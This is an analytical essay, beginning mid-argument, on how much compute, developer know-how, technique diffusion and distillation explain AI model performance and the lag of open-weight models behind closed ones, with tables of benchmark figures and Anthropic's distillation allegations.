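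The change between the two models is a better measure because the zero cancels out. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds, which is less than the 0.789 × (27.6 − 23.9) = 2.9 that the increase in compute alone would have added.

The 27.6 in that calculation is a guess, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. The team took figures for it and other closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. The guess puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, which is eight times the largest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model by September 2025 (about 5 × 10²⁶). The second column below uses Epoch AI's figure and keeps the regression's coefficients unchanged.

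| Source of the change in log-odds | GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (published) | GPT-4.5 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.6 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute is still by far the largest contribution, but its share of GPT-4.5's score falls from 88% to about 80%, and the growth in compute at the frontier from 5,000-fold to about 630-fold. The researchers also describe GPT-4.5 as inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which could be because the guess for its compute was high.

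Mertens and colleagues knew that these figures were uncertain and repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute contributed +1.5 to its improvement over Llama 2 70B. They took this to confirm that compute dominates. But the published numbers for this check are inconsistent. The four contributions sum to +1.2, the table gives a total of +2.5, and the two models' scores imply +1.8.

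A more serious problem is that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The study gives its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the calculation with all the parameters:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The arithmetic that the training run actually performed depends on the active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

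With the lower figure, compute contributes only +0.5 of the +1.8. DeepSeek-V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and scored 73%, compared with Llama's 30%. The corrected check suggests that better methods and data can matter more than compute even near the frontier, so it does not confirm the main result. But the check covers only one model, and DeepSeek also trained that model on output from its reasoning model R1, whose training compute the calculation leaves out.

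The slope is also uncertain. When the team split the 122 models from large developers into two halves by compute, the slope was 1.096 for the smaller models and 0.467 for the larger ones. With the lower slope, compute accounts for +1.7 of the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 on the published compute guess, or +1.3 on the lower one, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta grows from +0.3 to +0.7. Compute is still the largest factor, but by a much smaller margin. The lower slope isn't very reliable either, because it rests on 61 models, many with guessed compute, and random errors in those guesses would flatten it.

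Compute was probably the biggest single reason for GPT-4.5's score, but the evidence does not support a figure as exact as 88%.

### Cheaper models below the frontier

Developer effects matter more when the goal is to reach a modest score with little compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest models from large developers that scored at least 15%. In January 2023, this took 10^23.1 FLOP, with Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did it with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Using less compute alone would have lowered the log-odds by 1.4, but shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer from Google to Nvidia added 0.8, so the score rose slightly. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, but they did not publish the details of that result.

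The contrast with the frontier is partly due to how the models are selected. The highest-scoring models tend to be ones that used a lot of compute, because compute varies far more than any developer's factor. Even leaving out the top and bottom 5% of models, the largest used 1,321 times as much compute as the smallest. Choosing the smallest model above a fixed score favors unusually efficient models by design. The two methods would give different answers even if every company had the same advantage at every size.

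Developers of small models also have practical advantages that should make their training more efficient. A company can train a small model many times and improve the recipe, while a frontier run may use most of its chips for months. Makers of small models can also learn from larger, better ones, which frontier developers can't do. The team did find that developers of larger models tended to have lower compute factors, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

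Minitron shows how much this last advantage can distort the numbers. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) explains that Nvidia made the model from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters, instead of training it from scratch. The team measured which parts of Nemotron were most active on 1,024 samples of text, removed the least important ones, and retrained the rest to imitate the original model's predictions.

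The retraining took 94 billion tokens, which for a model of 4.2 billion parameters comes to about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. This matches the 10^21.4 in the MIT study, so the study evidently counts only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the parent model on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × 15.6 billion × 8 trillion = 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about six times the compute of Flan-UL2. If the parent counts, the 50-fold reduction becomes a sixfold increase.

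Much of the small model's ability comes from the parent. In one of the team's experiments, a pruned model reached a prediction error of 2.05 after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, while a model of similar size that started from random parameters only got down to 3.95. Whether to count the compute used to train the parent depends on the purpose. A company that already has the large model needs little extra compute to make the smaller one, but a newcomer has to train both unless someone else has released a suitable parent. Muralidharan and colleagues put the compute saving for a family of three models, including the parent, at 1.8-fold.

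### What a developer effect contains

A developer effect measures how good a company's models are for their compute, whatever the reason, although the study's title refers to a "secret sauce". Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, fine-tuning, teacher models and engineering skill as possible reasons, and none of these has to be secret. Nvidia, for example, published its pruning method with example code and released the Minitron weights. The method still counts towards Nvidia's 61-fold factor, the highest of any developer, because the regression doesn't separate public techniques from secret ones.

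Data is another example. A small-scale experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) showed that newer public datasets can save a lot of compute. If one developer switched to newer public data before its competitors, the regression would show a large developer effect even though no secret was involved.

Errors in the compute estimates also distort the developer effects. The study's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is about 18 times too high because it counts inactive parameters, which makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. DeepSeek's factor of 2.3, the lowest of the ten, is therefore probably too low. For closed models, compute has to be guessed, and a wrong guess makes the developer look more or less skilled than it is.

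The baseline is also unusual. The team could identify the training data of 211 base models, and 770 leaderboard entries are those models or variants of them. It assigned each variant the data of its base model. So many of the small developers were probably fine-tuning a model from a company such as Meta or Alibaba rather than training one from scratch, and a comparison with them reflects fine-tuning as much as the skill needed to build a model.

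Companies can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, developer effects mattered somewhat more at the frontier, and the estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. They suspect that some developers concentrated on mathematics. The resulting gains may reflect real skill, but they needn't make a model more efficient at anything else.

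Models from the same company differ too much in efficiency for a single shared method to explain all the variation. After accounting for compute, period and developer, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th percentile, and 186 times as efficient on MATH Level 5. A company with a valuable general method would presumably use it in most of its models. Specialised training, failed experiments and errors in the data could all contribute to these differences.

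Model effects could also include some secrets. The regression gives each developer the same advantage for the whole period, so if a company discovered something in late 2024, most of the benefit would appear as model effects. Using finer time periods gave similar results for developers, but there were too few models to test whether a company's advantage changed over time. A developer effect can therefore miss some of a company's secrets as well as overstate them.

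### Reasoning models and later evidence

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Their data did not include the compute used during reasoning, so the comparison would have been unfair. Including these models did not change the variation explained by each term, which is unsurprising with ten models out of more than 800. Progress at the frontier did become less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

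This is a major omission for a study of proprietary know-how, because OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, during the period it covers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then uses it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate is about nine times as much as it used. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary versions.

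Estimates for other pairs of models and other tests range from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10. A 10-fold gain would add 0.789 to a model's log-odds in the MIT regression, about as much as OpenAI's developer effect. But Epoch AI measured the gain mainly on mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most, and found hardly any benefit on tests such as creative writing. About half of the gain for Anthropic's Claude models came from letting the model produce more text before answering, which makes every answer more expensive. Some of the pairs are guesses, since outsiders don't know which ordinary model each reasoning model started from.

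No later study seems to have repeated the comparison between developers with reasoning models included. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it doesn't compare companies. It estimates the best score a developer could realistically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, defined as the score that 98% of models with that compute do not exceed. The study used about 5,000 existing test results and evaluated more than 2,000 further open-weight models. These include Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and some are as recent as March 2026.

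To see whether the boundary moved over time, they fitted it to the models of one period and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. If methods had improved, far more than 2% should have exceeded it. On MMLU-Pro and three other tests, the share stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2% from mid-2024 to March 2025. On MATH Level 5, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. The MMLU-Pro result agrees with the MIT regression, which found no shared progress on that test after mid-2024, though both studies rely heavily on the same leaderboard.

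At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary on MMLU-Pro is 56%, while the MIT equation predicts 19% for a small developer in the last period. The two studies may adjust differently for guessing, but this could explain only a few points of the gap. The best developers evidently get much better results from the same compute than typical ones, even though the best result on this test has hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and a test of following instructions. MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor test of post-training, and a company whose main secret was how to train models to reason through mathematics could look almost ordinary in the MIT study's main results.

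## How long techniques and capabilities take to reach other developers

OpenAI had an early version of its reasoning method by November 2023 and released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 came close to o1 on several tests in January 2025. OpenAI's lead lasted fourteen months if counted from the early version, or four months if counted from o1's release.

A technique spreads when another team can rebuild it, while a capability spreads when another team's model performs as well, whatever the method. A team may know how its rival built a model but lack the chips to do the same, or it may match the rival's scores without knowing how the rival got them. Most published figures describe how long capabilities take to spread, because outsiders can measure a model's performance much more easily than a team's knowledge.

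### Copying GPT-3

Ben Cottier traced the spread of OpenAI's GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Six of the others were similar to GPT-3 in design and had similar or better abilities.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first openly released equivalent was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was also the first replication of GPT-3 under Cottier's strict definition, which required training the same architecture from scratch and getting within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

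The two intervals had different causes. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips in 2020. Rethink Priorities concludes that they mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and would reliably improve with size. GPT-3 demonstrated both. DeepMind had also begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3, so the seven months are not purely the time it took to copy an idea.

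Smaller developers had trouble paying for the compute, and then finding people who could train a model as large as GPT-3. Data was a minor obstacle because it cost far less than compute, and most of the algorithmic ideas became public. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, used $49 million of compute. For Meta's OPT-175B, the estimates are $1.7 million and $6 million. Much of the drop came from better chips, since Meta's GPUs could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's.

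Money could also replace some of the know-how. Cottier estimated that a team with a compute budget of $10 million could replicate GPT-3 with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them, because it could afford mistakes. With only $2 million, a team would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. Skill in training large models was therefore worth several million dollars to a developer on a tight budget.

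The 23 months also include a long time in which Meta was not working on the problem. The OPT-175B project took about 78 days, 33 of them for training. A long gap between an invention and its copy can mean that copying it is difficult or that nobody with enough chips has tried.

DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so the gap looked to outsiders like more than 18 months when it was actually seven. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind delayed the paper by nine months and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-3's by four. It also estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have found GPT-3's capabilities, or the scaling laws behind them, about six months later. The 90% interval for that guess is one to 18 months.

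### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2 from hints

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of whether outsiders can rebuild a secret method. This DeepMind system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. A small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, on the same day.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the academics knew AlphaFold 2 applied attention to groups of related protein sequences and used a single trained network to get from sequences to a three-dimensional structure. They did not know the exact architecture, the training objective or the training innovations.

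In about seven months, the RoseTTAFold team came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. On a scale where 100% means a perfect match with the real structure, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. That leaves RoseTTAFold about twice as far from a perfect score. The details the team lacked about AlphaFold 2 could explain the difference, but so could compute. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, though the estimate depends on how fast the team's chips ran.

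### Reasoning models

OpenAI kept its reasoning method secret for longer. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, dates an early version called Q* to November 2023 at the latest. Ten months later, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which showed that a model could reason much better after reinforcement learning on long chains of steps, but the company disclosed little about the training.

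Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. DeepSeek-R1 came out a little over four months after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of its figure for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

If the rumour is true, a leading laboratory needed little more than the news that the method worked. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning brought a roughly tenfold compute gain, which makes this one of the most valuable secrets any AI company is known to have had. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew it.

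Fourteen months would be too high an estimate of the time it took to copy the method, because Q* was an early research result and not a finished model. But four months may be too low, because DeepSeek had published an important part of R1's training method seven months before o1 came out in September 2024.

### GRPO and Muon

That part was GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the training program has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. The usual method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network can be as large as the model itself. GRPO drops the second network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

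Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the answer's advantage. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

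Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on a small mathematics model. By September, Alibaba was using it for its Qwen2.5-Math models. Most other developers became interested only after January 2025, when R1 showed that the method could produce a leading reasoning model. Later that year, the Olmo 3 team based its reinforcement learning on GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

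Muon, the optimiser that evens out the strength of each update, came from outside the large companies. Keller Jordan and colleagues released it in October 2024 as part of an open contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. The code was public and free to copy, but nobody knew whether Muon would work in a model thousands of times larger.

In February 2025, Moonshot AI reported that the Muon optimiser, with two additions, needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the standard optimiser. One addition stopped the parameters from growing too large, and the other adjusted the size of each update to the shape of the matrix. In July 2025, Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, with a further fix to stop attention scores from growing too large. Zhipu adopted Muon the same year, and DeepSeek was using it by September 2026, in V4.1-Flash.

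| Technique | First public | Early copy or use elsewhere | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020, paper | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020, results only | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | about 7 months |
| GRPO | February 2024, paper | Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024, results only | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
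| Muon | October 2024, code | Moonshot's first tests, February 2025 | 4 months |

In these cases, developers took about as long to adopt fully published methods as to rebuild methods they had to guess. A team with a published formula doesn't have to guess, but it still has to be convinced that the method is worth a large training run. A famous result like o1 convinces teams of this even if it reveals almost nothing about the method.

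The sample is tiny, though, and leaves out any secret that nobody has reproduced. Competitors would also have much less reason to look for a technique whose benefits users can't see, such as a better way to filter data.

### How Epoch AI measures the capability lag

The most systematic figures on the lag in performance come from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. In May 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. They measured performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

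For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked back for the latest date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between the two dates.

The average lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". ECI scores are estimates, so the researchers recalculated them many times with random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

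For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But the scores are uncertain by several points. If the 5% test cannot distinguish K2.6 from the leading models of December, which scored two or three points higher, the count starts only on 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The lag at release was then about two and a half months. It keeps growing until a better open model comes out.

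The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That overestimates the lag, because other companies came close to GPT-5.5's score earlier. Still, "four months" is the most generous of several reasonable descriptions of the same data.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because it is small and the two averages cover periods of very different length.

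### Other tests, other lags

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend in cyber security. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One has about 20 computers, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled,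 which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. But that result may matter more in practice, since a real attacker has to carry out a long series of steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag depended heavily on the test. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the 32-step attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber attacks.

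These lags only cover levels that an open model has already reached. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI had ever measured, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open models will match them. In July, Kimi K3 still fell short of them in a joint British and American assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Leading American models averaged 76.2% and K3 averaged 32.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Nobody can convert that difference into months until an open model reaches 76%.

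The same problem affects general indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, about the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the lag of China's open-weight AI models at 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy.

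Mozilla also calculated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, since other estimates don't show such rapid convergence. This discrepancy suggests that the fitted rates are less reliable than the estimate of the lag.

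The newest estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, also open-weight, was 177 days behind. Despite this short lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

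| Source | Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI, January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, January – May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, July 2026 | nearly 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
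| Raschka | Past frontier scores, December 2026 | 93 days |

Most of these figures fall between three and seven months, but earlier lags could be much longer on some measures. SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks from 2023 and found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 then matched GPT-4o within about seven months.

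A released model is also usable only by those with the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model small enough for a single server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single GPU scores 23 points below. A hobbyist is therefore much further behind the frontier than a company with a data centre, which may be four months behind.

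### From capability lag to knowledge lag

None of these figures measures how far behind open developers are in know-how. A shortage of compute lengthens the capability lag even if a developer knows everything its rivals do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

If chips and methods together made the frontier's effective compute grow tenfold a year, a developer with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would be a year behind. The measured lag is shorter, so if this hypothetical growth rate is roughly right, something else must be helping open developers.

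One candidate is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that this can reduce the compute needed several times over. In the example, a threefold saving would shrink the developer's compute disadvantage from 10-fold to 3.3-fold, and its lag from twelve months to about six. That would match Epoch AI's strict estimate without any difference in knowledge. But a tenfold saving would cancel the whole compute shortage, and a six-month lag would then have to come from worse methods or data.

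Both versions fit the evidence. Buck and Anders favour the view that the capability lag understates how far open developers are behind in algorithms, because distillation lets them catch up faster in performance than in algorithms. They still doubt that the leading companies have much "secret sauce", since open developers stay close with less compute and worse data.

Tuning a model to do well on benchmarks also shortens the measured lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and the lag on these tests can be nearly twice as long. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. This makes lags measured before and after the change hard to compare.

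Even with perfect information, a developer would need time for a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. On that assumption, a lag of 93 days would leave no time to study the leading model, work out its methods and test them. Open developers must therefore have had most of what they needed before the closed model came out, whether from published papers, their own research or departing employees.

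MiniMax and Zhipu probably had to do some of the research themselves. They still use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying does not save them the cost of research.

Delayed releases also make the knowledge lag look shorter than it is. All the estimates start counting when a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for much longer. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Buck and Anders. If an open developer matches a model four months after its release, and the closed developer had already held it for seven months, the real gap is eleven months.

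Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Buck and Anders estimate that access to one company's private information is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their estimate is an informed guess, close to the median answer of the company employees they asked. It concerns information useful for making AI safe, so it may understate the lead in training methods, which they consider less important for safety.

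The delay could grow again. A company whose AI systems greatly accelerated its own research would feel less pressure to release its best models, and Buck and Anders expect it to keep more of them for internal use. The published lag could then stay at four months while the company's real lead grew much longer.

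## Training on the outputs of a rival's model

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. A developer that distils a rival's model gains part of its ability without learning how the rival built it. This may be one reason why open developers stay so close to the frontier with less compute. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is only about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

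### Probabilities and text

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. In classical distillation, the student trains on all of these probabilities:

Loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The alternative is to fine-tune the student on text the teacher wrote. The training program then has only the token w that the teacher picked, and the loss is −ln q(w). Many people call this distillation too, though Epoch AI points out that the term originally meant only the first method.

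Both methods change the student's score for each token in proportion to a target minus the student's current probability. In classical distillation, the target is the teacher's probability. When the student trains on the teacher's text, the target is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. The table uses invented numbers for the next word in "The animal in the snow was a".

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Change with probabilities | Change if the teacher wrote "dog" |
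|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| wolf | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| cat | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Training on the teacher's probabilities makes the student more likely to write "wolf", as it should be, but training on a single completion that says "dog" makes it less likely. If the teacher completes the sentence many times, 30% of the completions say "wolf", and the average change to the student is the same as with the probabilities. Text therefore contains the same information, but the student needs many completions to learn it.

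Classical distillation is practical when a developer can run the teacher model. Nvidia could do this for Minitron because it owned the larger parent model. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained, which an outsider could hardly do. Customers of a closed model usually get only text, so a competitor has to train on that text instead.

### From prompts to a trained student

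DeepSeek described the second method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company used its own model as the teacher and base models released by Alibaba and Meta as the students.

The team first collected prompts, mostly mathematics and programming problems. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each one, with its reasoning, and the team kept only the correct answers. A program could check some answers against a known result. For others, the team used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the answer matched the known result. The team also threw out reasoning that was hard to read, such as passages that mixed languages.

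This produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is less than a thousandth of the 5.5 trillion used to pre-train the larger Olmo 3 model. DeepSeek then fine-tuned each base model for two or three passes over the whole set, in batches of 64 examples, or between 25,000 and 38,000 updates per model.

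Epoch AI describes this experiment as classical distillation with token probabilities. But the paper's training settings list only fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, so the experiment seems to use the second method.

Discarding wrong answers can make a student better than its teacher. If the teacher solves a problem in two out of eight attempts, the student trains only on those two. DeepSeek's intermediate model, the teacher, scored 74.0% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The team then fine-tuned a fresh copy of its base model, which was as large as the teacher, on the 800,000 examples. This student scored 78.1%.

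### What smaller students retained

The finished R1 went through another round of reinforcement learning and reached 79.8%. Epoch AI compares R1 with four of the students, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. MATH consists of competition problems and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
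| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, the largest student came within 1.4 points of the intermediate model that wrote its reasoning examples, but on GPQA it was more than eight points behind. That makes sense if the examples teach a way of working through problems more easily than they add scientific knowledge. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of it on the harder tests. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

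The 32B student does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, though it needs far less memory, because R1 is a mixture of experts like DeepSeek-V3 and uses only some of its parameters for each token. The two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, while the 14B and 32B students started from general versions. The specialisation probably helped the small models on AIME and MATH, so a general model of their size might have done even worse.

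### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI found that on GPQA, the students did as well as ordinary models that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, they matched models that had used several orders of magnitude more. The difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on which subjects the examples cover, and a developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate it.

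According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while using a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was one part of a long training process, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The figure also excludes the compute used by the developers of the teacher models.

OpenAI's "mini" models are another example. Epoch AI infers from their speed that they could have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, which voters may rarely ask.

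Epoch AI bases its estimate of a several-fold saving on this evidence. Epoch doubts that the saving reaches tenfold if the student has to keep about 95% of the teacher's performance across many subjects. The 32B student would not meet that standard, because it kept 97% of R1's score on MATH but only 91% on AIME and 87% on GPQA. The evidence also mixes savings in tokens with savings in parameters, so even the several-fold estimate is a rough guess.

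### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used resellers to get around this.

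Anthropic made further accusations in June and September. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports the June claim, which Anthropic made to US senators. The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). All the numbers in the table are Anthropic's allegations.

| Accusation | Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period |
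|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million | April–June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May–July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May–July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
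| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June–July |

Anthropic said in February that it had identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, account data and information from other companies. It claimed to have traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and to have matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Researchers outside these companies have looked for signs of distillation in the words that different models overuse. These patterns suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is.

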